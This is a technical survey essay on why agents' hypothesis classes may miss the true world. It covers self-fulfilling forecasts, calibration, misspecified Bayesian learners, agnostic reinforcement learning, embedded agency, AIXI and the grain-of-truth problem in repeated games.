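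In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a separate article, argued that a public forecast can be accurate even if people react to it. A self-consistent forecast, one that is still correct after people react, exists whenever the true probability of the event changes continuously with the forecast. The true probability minus the forecast is at least 0 when the forecast is 0, and at most 0 when the forecast is 1. Because this difference changes continuously, it must equal 0 for some forecast, and that forecast is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

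The station treats its own forecast as an unknown number, computes only how drivers would react to it, and solves for the unknown, so it never has to simulate itself. A model of the drivers may take very little computation. In this case, then, an agent can predict a world that responds to its forecasts without a hypothesis as computationally complex as itself.

The station does have to know how the drivers react. Simon's argument was about elections, and Scriven objected that Simon's pollster succeeds only because he knows what the voters don't, namely how they would have voted without a forecast and how forecasts change their votes. Using each result as the next forecast doesn't always make up for lacking this knowledge. If the reaction to a forecast p is 0.8 − 0.5p, the forecasts can run 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and so on, and the error halves each time. If the reaction is 1.2 − 1.5p, the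 correct forecast is 0.48, but a station that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.45, 0.525 and about 0.41, getting further from 0.48 each time.

No self-consistent forecast exists for the contradicting world. The probability of a one is 1 for every forecast up to 1/2 and 0 for every forecast above it, so the probability never equals the forecast. Scriven argued that elections can contain such a jump. Suppose 55 percent of voters favour a candidate, but 10 percent of the electorate will abandon her if a poll shows her winning. A forecast of victory leaves her with 45 percent, and a forecast of defeat leaves her with 55. If only 4 percent would abandon her, a forecast of 51 percent would be correct.

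Scriven also thought that an avoider could defeat statistical forecasts as easily as exact ones. If the forecast is that he will turn left 30 percent of the time, he turns left 70 percent of the time. But this rule is continuous, and a forecast of 50 percent comes true under it. To defeat every forecast, he needs a rule with a jump in it. If the jump is at 50 percent and he randomises equally there, a forecast of 50 percent is correct again. Reflective oracles depend on this kind of randomisation.

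In a market, people react to a forecast indirectly, through prices and each other's trades, so it is harder to tell whether a correct forecast exists. J. S. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. A statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

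### Calibration against a world that knows the odds

When no self-consistent forecast exists, a forecaster can still aim for calibration. If a forecaster is calibrated, a one appears about 30 percent of the time when the forecast probability of a one is 0.3. In a world that contradicts its forecasts, any forecaster that doesn't randomise is badly calibrated, because a one appears every time the forecast is 0.3. Legg credits the statistician Philip Dawid with observing that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on some sequences.

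In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can avoid this by randomising, if the world's next bit is fixed before the random draw. The bit may depend on the forecaster's method and the odds of each possible forecast, but not on which forecast is drawn.

One simple method uses forecasts of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each value, the forecaster keeps a running total of how many more ones appeared than it had forecast. If any value has a total of zero, it forecasts that value. Otherwise it finds two neighbouring values where the lower one has a positive total and the higher one a negative total. Such a pair must exist, because the total at 0 can never be negative and the total at 1 can never be positive.

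Suppose the total is 3 at the forecast 0.4 and −1 at 0.5. The forecaster then chooses 0.4 with probability 1/4 and 0.5 with probability 3/4, in inverse proportion to the sizes of the totals. The sum of the two squared totals is 10. If the world outputs a one, the expected sum rises to about 10.43, and if it outputs a zero, to about 10.38. The increase is small either way because a bit that would move the total at one forecast away from zero would move the total at the other toward zero. Over a long run, the frequency of ones comes close to the forecast for every value the forecaster uses regularly, and a finer grid of forecasts reduces the remaining error.

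Calibration is much weaker than good prediction. On the sequence 101010…, a forecaster that always gives probability 1/2 is perfectly calibrated in the long run but never uses the pattern. Randomising the forecasts also leaves the log loss high. A world that can compute the probabilities of the different forecasts can output the bit with the lower average probability, which is at most 1/2. The average log loss over the possible forecasts is never less than the log loss of their average, so the forecaster's expected log loss is at least one bit per step, even while its forecasts are calibrated.

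## A coin predictor whose hypotheses all miss the truth

A Bayesian agent can also go wrong in a world that ignores its forecasts. Gelb's 2025 post gives a simple example. An agent watches a long series of coin flips. It assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has a fixed bias, meaning an unknown but constant probability of heads. At the start, it considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. If it has seen h heads in N flips, its forecast for heads on the next flip works out at

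(h + 1)/(N + 2),

a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. The first forecast is 1/2, and after three heads in four flips it is 4/6.

### Three worlds

Suppose first that the flips come from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. After 1,000 flips the agent has seen about 700 heads, so its forecast is close to 0.7, and it gets closer as the flips continue. Strictly speaking, the prior has no grain of truth even here, because it spreads its weight over a continuum of biases and gives each exact bias weight zero. But every interval around 0.7 has positive weight, which is enough for the agent's forecasts of the next flip to converge to 0.7.

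In the second world, heads and tails alternate, starting with heads. The forecast is 1/2 before each heads and slightly above 1/2 before each tails. This is the agent's contradicting world, provided the coin in that world lands heads whenever the forecast is exactly 1/2. The damage is limited, because the forecast settles at 1/2 and no coin hypothesis does better. Gelb calls this a reasonable approximation. An agent that believes this approximation will turn down unfavourable bets on the next flip, but it will never notice that it could win every bet.

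The third world produces one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, doubling the length of the run each time. After 31 flips the agent has seen 21 heads, so its forecast for heads is 22/33, or 2/3. The next 32 flips are all tails. The agent favours heads for the first 11 of them, and only then does its forecast fall to 1/2. The same thing happens in every later run:

| Flips so far | Heads so far | Forecast for heads | Next run | Flips for which the agent favours the wrong side |
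|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 0.667 | 8 tails | 3 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.353 | 16 heads | 5 |
| 31 | 21 | 0.667 | 32 tails | 11 |
| 63 | 21 | 0.338 | 64 heads | 21 |
| 127 | 85 | 0.667 | 128 tails | 43 |

The forecast swings between 2/3 and about 1/3 forever, and each swing takes twice as long as the one before. Meanwhile the agent grows more confident. After 32,767 flips, it is about 95 percent sure that the bias is within roughly half a percentage point of 2/3. The next 32,768 flips are all tails, after which the agent is even surer that the bias is close to 1/3.

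This sequence takes almost no computation. A flip is heads if its number, written in binary, has an odd number of digits. If the agent's designer gave this rule a weight of 1/100 and left the rest to the coin hypotheses, the rule would hold more than half the weight after six flips. The agent would also do well without the exact rule if its hypotheses allowed somebody to swap the coin now and then, since the first million flips contain only 19 changes of side.

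The third world is missing from the class because the class is narrow, and a larger class could include it with little extra computation. But no enlargement includes every world, because for each enlarged agent there is another world that contradicts its predictions.

### What the agent can still count on

On any sequence, the agent still predicts nearly as well as the best coin. The log-loss inequality doesn't apply directly, because no single coin has positive weight, but a similar argument works. Let C be the number of ways to arrange h heads among N flips. The agent starts out considering every number of heads from 0 to N equally likely, and every arrangement of a given number equally likely, so it gives the observed sequence a probability of

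1/((N + 1)·C).

A coin of any bias also gives all C arrangements the same probability. These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so each is at most 1/C. The agent's total loss therefore exceeds the best coin's by at most log₂(N + 1) bits, which is 6 bits after 63 flips and about 20 after a million.

After 63 flips in the third world, the agent has lost 60.6 bits. The best coin in hindsight, with a bias of 1/3, has lost 57.9, so the agent is well within the bound. But even that coin does hardly better than a forecaster that gave every flip a probability of 1/2, which would have lost 63 bits. A forecaster that used the rule would have lost none.

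### Why acting is harder than predicting

Suppose an agent opens one of two doors every morning. Its hypotheses disagree about how often the left door pays a coin, but they all agree that the right door pays nothing, so the agent always opens the left door. In fact the left door pays one coin on half the days, and the right door would pay ten coins every day. The agent's forecasts for the left door become about as accurate as anyone's could be, but it never sees evidence against its view of the right door. It earns on average 9.5 coins a day less than it could.

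Like the merging of opinions theorem, the log-loss inequality covers only the observations that the agent receives. Forecasters watching the same coin see the same flips whatever they predict, but when an agent chooses which door to open, its choice affects what it sees. Its mistakes can therefore keep it from seeing the evidence that would correct them.

An obvious remedy is to open each door at random from time to time and record the average payouts. This works well with two doors that the agent can try repeatedly. But if the prize lies at the end of one particular route through 30 left-or-right choices, the agent would almost never find it by chance. Opening doors at random can also be disastrous if some of them lock behind the agent.

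Choosing a policy for its low regret under every hypothesis in the class doesn't guarantee that it will do well outside the class. Regret is how much less a policy earns than the best policy for the world in question. Suppose the coin watcher can also press a button that costs one coin and does nothing, and its policy is to press it before every flip until the flips first differ from those of the third world. If the flips come from a coin, a mismatch soon occurs, and the policy wastes only about two coins on average, whatever the coin's bias. In the third world, it wastes a coin on every flip forever. An agent that maximises expected reward under its own mixture wouldn't press the button, because under every one of its hypotheses, pressing only loses a coin.

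### Learning without a true hypothesis

Learning theorists call a guarantee agnostic if it doesn't assume the truth is in the hypothesis class. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that the theory of agnostic guarantees is rich for prediction but much less so for reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act from rewards.

Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, describes the theory of learning from labelled examples as "more or less complete". Given enough examples, a learner can do nearly as well as the best yes-or-no predictor in a class, whatever the source of the data, exactly when the class has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the predictors in the class can label in every possible way. The learner picks the predictor that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. With 1,000 predictors, about 10,000 examples are enough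 to give a 99 percent chance that the chosen predictor's error rate is within five percentage points of the best.

This is possible because each example tests all 1,000 predictors at once. A trial run of one policy tests another policy only as far as both would have taken the same actions. Testing 1,000 policies separately to the same accuracy takes about ten million runs. According to a theorem Li cites, the learner can't do much better in the worst case, because for some classes of policies the number of runs must grow in proportion to the number of policies, unless the number of states or of possible action sequences is smaller.

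Learning can be much faster if the policies in the class mostly agree. Li measures this by the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies could reach at any one step of a deterministic world. If each policy departs from a common default in only one state, this number is at most one more than the number of steps in a run. The number largely determines how many samples the learner needs if it can rewind a simulator to any state it has already visited, but a learner that has to start every run from the beginning can still need many samples when the number is small.

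Agnostic learning can be infeasible in the worst case, even with a simulator and in a world that looks easy to explore. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, show that neither rewinding to earlier states nor starting runs from a well-spread selection of states makes it efficient in general. With both kinds of access, they obtain an efficient method for worlds with few hidden states but possibly a vast number of observations, each of which belongs to only one hidden state. A game or simulator may allow this access, but the real world rarely does.

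Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, restrict the policy class instead. They prove bounds for three algorithms, assuming that any blend of two policies in the class is also in the class and that, roughly, a small change within the class can always improve a policy that is far worse than the best one.

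These results are useful for an agent that can't hold the true world as a hypothesis, because they compare the agent with policies it can run and don't require it to describe the world. But even the best of those policies may perform poorly.

### Paying for the distance from the truth

Other guarantees compare the agent with the best policy of all and add a penalty for how far the truth lies outside the class. Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, proved a bound of this type for agents that estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward to expect from it onwards, as a weighted sum of features of the situation. If each of the H steps in a run uses d features, the regret over K runs is at most about

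H·d·√K + H·√d·I·K,

up to constant and logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of learning. It grows more slowly than K, so its share per run shrinks to zero. The second term grows in proportion to K, so its share per run stays the same however long the agent learns.

The inherent Bellman error, I, measures the distance between the class and the truth. Each estimate in the class for the next step's values implies exact values for the current step, which the class may not contain. Over all such estimates, I is the largest error that remains when the agent approximates the implied values with the closest estimate in the class.

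Suppose a run has ten steps with four features each, the total reward is at most 1, and I is 0.01. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the bound per run is 40/√K + 0.2. That is 0.6 after 10,000 runs and 0.24 after a million, and it never falls below 0.2. If I is 0.05, the second term alone is 1 per run, the most the agent could lose, so the bound guarantees nothing. Zanette and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

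Because I concerns only values, it can be small even if the world contains computations far beyond the agent, provided they hardly affect the agent's reward. But the algorithm must be given I in advance, and an agent that can't represent the true world may be unable to tell how far off it is. Zanette and colleagues mention a method that doesn't need I, but it works only for one-step problems in which the available actions never change. They also left open whether their own algorithm has an efficient version for runs of more than one step.

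*Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) adds a penalty of this kind to a regret bound for one-step decisions, where the agent sees a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward. The penalty is small only if some function in the class is close to the true reward for every situation and action, so one badly modelled situation is enough to make it large.

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that are also penalized for straying from a reference policy, as language models often are during fine-tuning. Its guarantees don't assume realizability, as earlier ones for this setting did, but the main results again require the agent to know the size of the misspecification. For tasks with several steps, Hong and colleagues also have to assume that the agent's error estimates are valid.

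The bounds in this group assume that the world responds to what the agent does, not to the policy behind it. This assumption fails if something in the world predicts the agent. Suppose a supplier sends good stock, worth 10, to shops it expects to tip, and poor stock, worth 2, to the others. A tip costs 1. A shop that reliably tips earns 9 per delivery, and one that never tips earns 2. But whichever stock arrives, the shop earns 1 more if it doesn't tip. If it learns the value of each action from experience, it will drift towards not tipping and end up earning 2 per delivery.

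Not tipping is what decision theorists call a ratifiable policy, meaning that it is the best response to how the world reacts to it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about agents that learn action values in worlds that react to their policies. These agents can converge only to ratifiable policies, and may not converge to the best policy.

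## An agent whose own computer is part of its world

A delivery robot works in a storeroom and carries its processor on its back, so the processor is one of the objects in the room it has to model. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue that an agent in this position can't hold an exact model of its world. An exact model of the room would include an exact model of the robot, which would have to be as "big" as the whole robot. The model would also have to include the shelves and parcels, so it couldn't fit inside the robot.

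If "big" refers to the length of a description, the argument fails. It works much better if "big" refers to running time.

### A program that contains its own description

Here is an English instruction that describes itself:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction prints the whole line, including the quoted part. The same words serve once as an instruction and once as material to copy. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, implies that whatever a program can do with program texts, some program can do with its own text. For example, if one program can count the letters in program texts, another can count the letters in its own text. The same goes for simulating a text or searching it for errors. Demski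 and Garrabrant use quining in an example where an agent and its universe are two short programs that refer to each other.

The robot's memory changes all the time, and one part of it can't hold a copy of every state the whole memory might be in. But the robot doesn't need a copy, because it can read its memory directly.

A complete description of the world may also be short. A few lines of code can print every string of 1,000 bits, although almost any one of those strings takes about 1,000 bits to describe. Jürgen Schmidhuber applies this to universes in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*. A program that runs all possible universes can be much shorter than one that runs a single, arbitrarily chosen universe, though running them all takes a lot of time.

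To predict what the robot will see, the hypothesis must also specify the robot's place in such a program's output. For the list of strings, this takes about 1,000 bits, which cancels the reduction in length. The reduction remains if the world has simple laws and a simple starting state, because picking out one of 10³⁰ places and times takes only about 100 bits, whereas a gigabyte of memory holds eight billion. According to *Introducing the Computable Universe* (2012), our own universe may have a description far shorter than itself, though Seth Lloyd and David Deutsch, among others, disagree.

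Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the starting state. Even then, it could work out the consequences only very roughly. They call this uncertainty about what follows from one's own beliefs "logical uncertainty."

### Counting the steps

Suppose the robot's processor runs a billion steps per second, and the robot has one second to choose between the left and right aisles. To predict where it will be just after the choice, it simulates its own program. Even if each simulated step takes only one real step, the simulation needs a billion steps to reach the choice. But the robot also has to read its sensors, which takes 100 million steps. That leaves only 900 million steps for the simulation, so it doesn't reach the choice in time.

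Giving the robot more time doesn't help. If it runs T steps before it acts and spends O of them on other work, the simulation has T − O steps but needs T. It falls short whenever O is at least 1, however large T is. A faster processor doesn't help either, because it speeds up the simulation and the rest of the program equally.

The robot can finish the simulation while it charges overnight, replaying the morning's decision exactly and getting the right answer many hours late. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, describe a similar case, in which scientists scan a cook's apartment in the evening and leave a computer locked in a safe to simulate what he will make for breakfast. The computer may not finish until after he has eaten. Krumm and Müller argue that the delay is irrelevant to whether the cook has free will. But an agent that needs a prediction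 to decide how to act can't use one that arrives after it has acted.

Most agents avoid part of the problem by treating their next action as an input. The robot has to predict what will happen if it takes the left aisle, but not whether it will take it. This approach doesn't cover the later choices that a long plan depends on, or the physical effects of the computation. For example, the processor gives off heat, so an exact forecast of the room's temperature would depend on which steps the processor runs.

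The step count also assumes that the robot has to simulate its program step by step, which is sometimes unnecessary. If the program always sends the robot to its charger when the battery is below 10 percent, the robot can predict that choice with a single comparison. Stephen Wolfram has suggested that many systems, perhaps including people, allow no such shortcuts, a property he calls computational irreducibility. Krumm and Müller conjecture that any computer able to reproduce the output of every program must use some form of step-by-step simulation for most programs, but they could not settle the question.

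Lloyd (2013) proves a weaker result in *A Turing test for free will*. He considers all programs that answer yes-or-no questions within a time limit, counting a failure to answer as a no. If a general method could work out every program's answer within the same limit, one of these programs could use it to predict its own answer and then give the opposite, just as the contradicting world does. So any general method must sometimes take longer than the program it predicts.

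Lloyd also claims that predicting a decision always takes at least as much effort as making it. The charging rule is a counterexample. His proof shows only that the robot can't have a method that predicts, in time, every program like its own, including whichever one it runs.

### Self-modification and successors

In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb lists several settings in which irreflexivity makes the true world nonrealizable. One is any world that contains the hardware the agent runs on, since other things in the world can affect that hardware. Unless the agent has a shortcut for computing its predictions, it can't have a model of such a world that gives exact predictions in time. It can still know useful things about its hardware, such as that a flat battery will stop it or that water will destroy its processor.

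An agent that modifies itself needs a model of itself, and Gelb argues that this model can't be perfect. She is right about a model of the agent's behaviour, but the robot can have a perfect copy of its own code and prove useful things about it. Suppose it sorts parcel labels by comparing every pair, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 parcels. A better method takes about 10,000. The robot can prove from the two programs' code, without running either, that both methods give the same order for every list. It can then switch methods, knowing that it will get the same lists sooner.

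Other changes are much harder to assess. If the robot rewrites the rule by which it learns, its later decisions will depend on data it hasn't seen, and there may be no short proof about them. Gelb worries that an agent's goals may change along with its abilities. For example, training might produce a system that contains a second optimiser with a different goal.

Her list also includes agents that build more intelligent successors. Suppose the robot's successor takes a trillion computational steps to choose each route through the storeroom. The old robot would need about 17 minutes to simulate one choice, too long to check each route in advance. But it can build the successor so that it first calculates the old robot's route and replaces it only if it finds a shorter one. The old robot then knows that no new route will be longer than its own, though it can't predict any of them. The guarantee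 covers only length, so a shorter route could still be worse in other ways, such as leading through wet paint.

Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of trust Vingean reflection. The agent relies on a future self to pursue its goals without predicting exactly what that self will do. They compare it to planning a drive through an unfamiliar city without planning every step. Existing results cover only limited types of agents, such as those that aim for a fixed standard of "good enough".

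One obstacle, trusting a successor, would remain even with unlimited computing power. If an agent trusts its successor because they reason in the same way, it has to assume that whatever this reasoning proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove, so an agent that assumes this for every statement becomes inconsistent. An agent that trusts its successors without a reason may put off a task forever, because each version can leave the task to the next.

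The agent could instead decide in advance how its successor should react to each possible observation, but this is a larger problem than choosing one action. With four actions and ten observations, there are over a million ways to assign an action to each observation, and the agent, which is less capable than its successor, would have to find the best one.

### When an inexact hypothesis is enough

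The obvious objection is that a hypothesis doesn't have to be exact to be useful. The robot can find its way around with a floor plan that leaves out the scratches on the floor. *Embedded World-Models*, a blog version of the argument in *Embedded Agency* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), grants much of this, because the log-loss bound doesn't need a true hypothesis. AIXI's bound holds relative to every computable predictor, so AIXI doesn't have to assume that the world is computable.

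Most other guarantees disappear without realizability. MIRI notes that beliefs can swing back and forth forever, as the coin watcher's can, that estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad, and that the agent can be mistaken about causes. The known guarantees for AIXI's actions all assume realizability. One is that AIXI earns the highest possible expected reward if the world is drawn from its own prior, which is little more than AIXI's definition. Another covers a variant that picks a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and acts for a while as if it were true. This variant's behaviour approaches the best possible in worlds that some program can generate, possibly using random bits.

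A weaker assumption is that one of the agent's hypotheses is the best, even if none is true. The forum post *Reflective Bayesianism* gives an example where this fails too. An agent watches a fair coin but has only two hypotheses, that heads has probability 1/3 and that it has probability 2/3. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. After 10,000 flips, heads could easily lead by 100, and the agent would then favour the second hypothesis by about 10³⁰ to one. Sooner or later tails will lead by as much, and the agent will be just as sure of the first.

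While the agent is sure of either hypothesis, it loses on average about 1.085 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit for a forecast of 1/2. Its predictions are only slightly worse than they could be, even though its confidence is absurd. It would do better to add the fair coin to its hypotheses. It would also do better to keep the two weights equal, which gives the correct forecast of 1/2 but violates Bayesian updating.

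The floor plan may work well for the robot for years, but the standard theorems can't show this. The designer has to rely on testing, or on a bound that measures how far the model is from the truth.

### Coarse self-models

Astronomers can use Kepler's laws to predict a gas planet's orbit without tracking the planet's molecules. Krumm and Müller use this example to show that simple rules can describe important properties of a very complex system. An agent might predict itself in a similar way.

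*World-models containing self-models* gives an example where even a crude self-model matters. A system learns how each action changes the state of the world, then plans by searching through possible sequences of actions. One action brings a fairly large reward but forces the system to do nothing for the rest of the episode. The planner misses this because it assumes the system can always choose freely.

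Suppose an episode has ten steps and the robot earns 1 for every step it works. Once per episode, it can press a button that pays 3 but locks its wheels until the end. The planner expects to earn 12 from pressing the button and working the other nine steps, whenever it presses. If it presses at the first step, it actually earns 3. The post's remedy is to learn a second model that predicts the next state from the current one, without being told the action. This model learns from experience that the robot stands still after pressing the button. The planner can then work out that it should press only at the last step, which earns 12.

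This self-model takes very little computation because it records only regularities in the robot's behaviour. A commenter objected that it leaves out the robot's source code. Suppose the code contains a line that shuts the robot down after a million deliveries. The robot could not learn this from records of its first 999,999 deliveries, but it could by reading the line. The commenter wanted an integrated model that lets the robot reason about its code when this helps it predict the world.

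The difficulty is how much code-driven computation a hypothesis would have to reason about. If the agent runs all 20-bit programs, each hypothesis must reason about a computation roughly a million times longer than its own. A hypothesis can do this for the shutdown line, where reading a small part of the code is enough, but nobody in the exchange had a general theory of when this is possible. The post's author and the commenter eventually agreed that self-modelling is mainly a case of the wider problem of predicting large computations with small ones.

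*Embedded Agency* describes a difficulty that coarse models create. An agent with several models at different levels of detail has to decide when to switch between them and what to do when they disagree. The robot's coarse model might predict that it will reach the charger in 40 seconds, while a detailed model of its wheels predicts that it will get stuck on the way. The disagreement may come from a harmless approximation error, or one of the models may be badly wrong.

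### AIXI as part of its world

For AIXI, the obstacle is computability rather than running time. Its hypotheses are the lower semicomputable worlds, those whose probabilities a program can approach steadily from below. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI itself is not lower semicomputable.

AIXI also treats its actions as inputs from outside the world and assumes that nothing in the world can overwrite its policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. They study the most direct alternative, which they call joint AIXI. It treats actions and observations as a single sequence, predicts it with Solomonoff's mixture of all lower semicomputable hypotheses, and plans with those predictions.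 Researchers had usually assumed that this agent would fail, but nobody had proved it.

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI's predictions in a simple world where each observation copies the action just before it, like a lamp that is on exactly when its switch is on. They show that for some infinite sequences of switch settings, the mixture's probability for the correct state of the lamp does not converge to 1, and the total probability it gives to the lamp's behaviour, given the settings, falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI gives this world a fixed positive weight, so the corresponding probability never falls below that weight. Joint AIXI has no such lower bound because its hypotheses also gain weight for predicting the switch settings, whether or not they predict the lamp well.

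The probabilities in Solomonoff's mixture can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the agent rescales them at each step to add up to 1, it eventually predicts every deterministic computable world correctly, including the lamp, whatever actions it takes. So in the bad cases, the missing probability goes to the possibility that the sequence will end, and almost none goes to the wrong state of the lamp, which makes the failure milder than it first appears. Wyeth and Hutter think rescaling is unlikely to work in random worlds too, but the question is open.

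The negative result requires an uncomputable sequence of actions chosen to cause trouble. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI's own policy would ever produce one, so the result doesn't show that joint AIXI would behave badly. They also have no result on how quickly the rescaled version learns.

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a more radical model, in which the agent is just some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Demski and Garrabrant object that it measures the agent's intelligence from the viewpoint of a designer outside the world, which no embedded agent can take.

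### Agents simulated inside a larger computation

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Alex Lewandowski and colleagues also place the agent inside a larger computation and study how its limited size restricts it. They start from the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is so much larger than any agent that the agent should keep adapting instead of settling on a final solution. Their worlds follow the same local rule everywhere and can carry out any computation. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a pattern in a finite part of such a world.

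Even an agent that knows the whole rule can't predict far ahead. To predict one cell of the Game of Life one step ahead, it generally needs to know the current states of a 3 × 3 block of cells. For two steps it needs 5 × 5 cells, and for 1,000 steps about four million. Unless its surroundings are simple, the agent soon needs more information than it can observe or store, even to predict one of its own cells.

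Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the usual picture of an agent and its environment can still apply. If only the agent's input cells affect its internal state from outside over some fixed number of steps, the agent is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a POMDP. They also prove that the agent can never produce some behaviours, because it has a finite number of internal states. For example, an agent with eight states and an unchanging input must begin to repeat itself within eight steps.

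The other theorems concern interactivity, which is the description complexity of an agent's future behaviour minus the description complexity of that behaviour given the agent's past. A robot that repeats one movement forever scores low because its behaviour is simple to describe. A robot that moves at random also scores low, because its past doesn't help to describe its future. An agent's maximum interactivity lies between a fixed fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, up to constants.

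Another theorem shows that an agent trying to maximise a practical version of interactivity, based on prediction errors, is always limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) sets these same two conditions for a test of continual learning. That earlier paper gives the example of predicting Rule 110, a one-dimensional relative of the Game of Life, when part of the row of cells is hidden.

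The result about learning depends heavily on the goal. The practical measure of interactivity compares the errors of a predictor that has stopped learning with those of one that continues, so an agent whose predictor stops learning scores zero by definition. An agent with another goal, such as keeping a storeroom tidy, might lose nothing by stopping. Interactivity is also hard to pursue in practice. In experiments where agents observed only their own actions, deep networks with a standard nonlinearity failed to sustain it, while deep linear networks succeeded, and larger ones reached higher levels.

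These theorems concern an agent's memory and the description complexity of its behaviour, and none of them shows that an agent can't predict itself. Running time comes up only in a remark in the appendix of *The World Is Bigger!*. The world may take several steps to carry out one step of the agent's program. If it takes 1,000, any event that lasts fewer than 1,000 steps may be over before the agent can respond.

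## Two Bayesian players who must predict each other

Alice and Bob play matching pennies. Each secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and then both show their coins. Alice wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. Alice has a copy of Bob's program, so she could run it to see what he will play. But Bob's program starts by running Alice's, which runs Bob's, and so on, so neither ever chooses a side. Alice could stop the simulation after 100 levels and make a fixed guess, but Bob could then win every round by simulating 101.

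Game theorists usually avoid this regress by assuming that the players are in a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) see no convincing reason for a Bayesian player to start out in equilibrium. Someone whose opponent in rock, paper, scissors has mostly played rock would naturally play paper rather than choose at random.

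### Players who learn about each other

A Bayesian player starts with a class of strategies the opponent might use. A strategy gives the probability of each action after every possible history. Alice is guaranteed to learn to predict Bob if her class contains his strategy. But Bob is a Bayesian too, so his strategy is a best response to his own beliefs about Alice. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players whose beliefs cover the whole class.

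*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) considers players who repeat the same game forever. They know their own payoffs, see all past actions, discount later payoffs and play best responses to their beliefs. The paper proves that if each player's beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, then with probability one all the players come to predict future play accurately. From some round on, play is almost the same as in an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. The players can still be wrong about what would have happened after moves that nobody made.

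One small class that works consists of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. A player always earns more in that round by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Every strategy in the class cooperates either forever or until a certain round, after which it always defects. If the other player defects first, it defects from then on. If Alice believes that Bob uses one of these strategies, her best response is to cooperate until just before she expects him to defect, and then to defect forever. That strategy is also in the class, so both players have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

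If the class also includes tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response to beliefs over the larger class is no longer in the class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* calls this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

### Two impossibility results

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed how hard it is to find a larger class. Suppose Alice and Bob each consider three strategies possible for the other: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin flip every round. Each could learn to predict any of the three. But a best response for Alice is to copy Bob's first move in every later round, and a best response for Bob is to play the opposite of Alice's first move. Neither response is one of the three strategies, because those don't react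 to what the opponent does.

If both open with heads, Alice then plays heads forever and Bob plays tails forever. Alice has seen both a head and a tail from Bob, so her only remaining hypothesis is the fair coin. She loses every later round, but because she gives heads a probability of 1/2 each time, she believes no other strategy would do better.

A larger class leads to the same difficulty. For any deterministic strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that beats it in every round. If Alice's beliefs allow her to learn to predict Bob's strategy, she can stop losing to it, so her original strategy was not a best response. The 1996 working-paper version applies this argument to classes with a complexity limit, such as all strategies that remember at most the last ten rounds. If the players can learn to predict every strategy in the class, their best responses exceed the limit. Raising the limit makes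 the best responses more complex too, just as the farm's program became more complex each time its designer added a rule.

The argument requires Bob's winning strategy to be in the class, which Nachbar ensures with conditions he calls neutrality. Roughly, the class must not depend on the payoffs, must treat the players and their actions alike, and must allow trivial changes such as swapping heads and tails. For every randomising strategy, it must also contain a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomising one might take. The theorem covers games in which neither player has an action that is at least as good as the others whatever the opponent does, provided the players care little enough about the future. For matching pennies, it holds however patient they are. Nachbar proved a more general version in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003).

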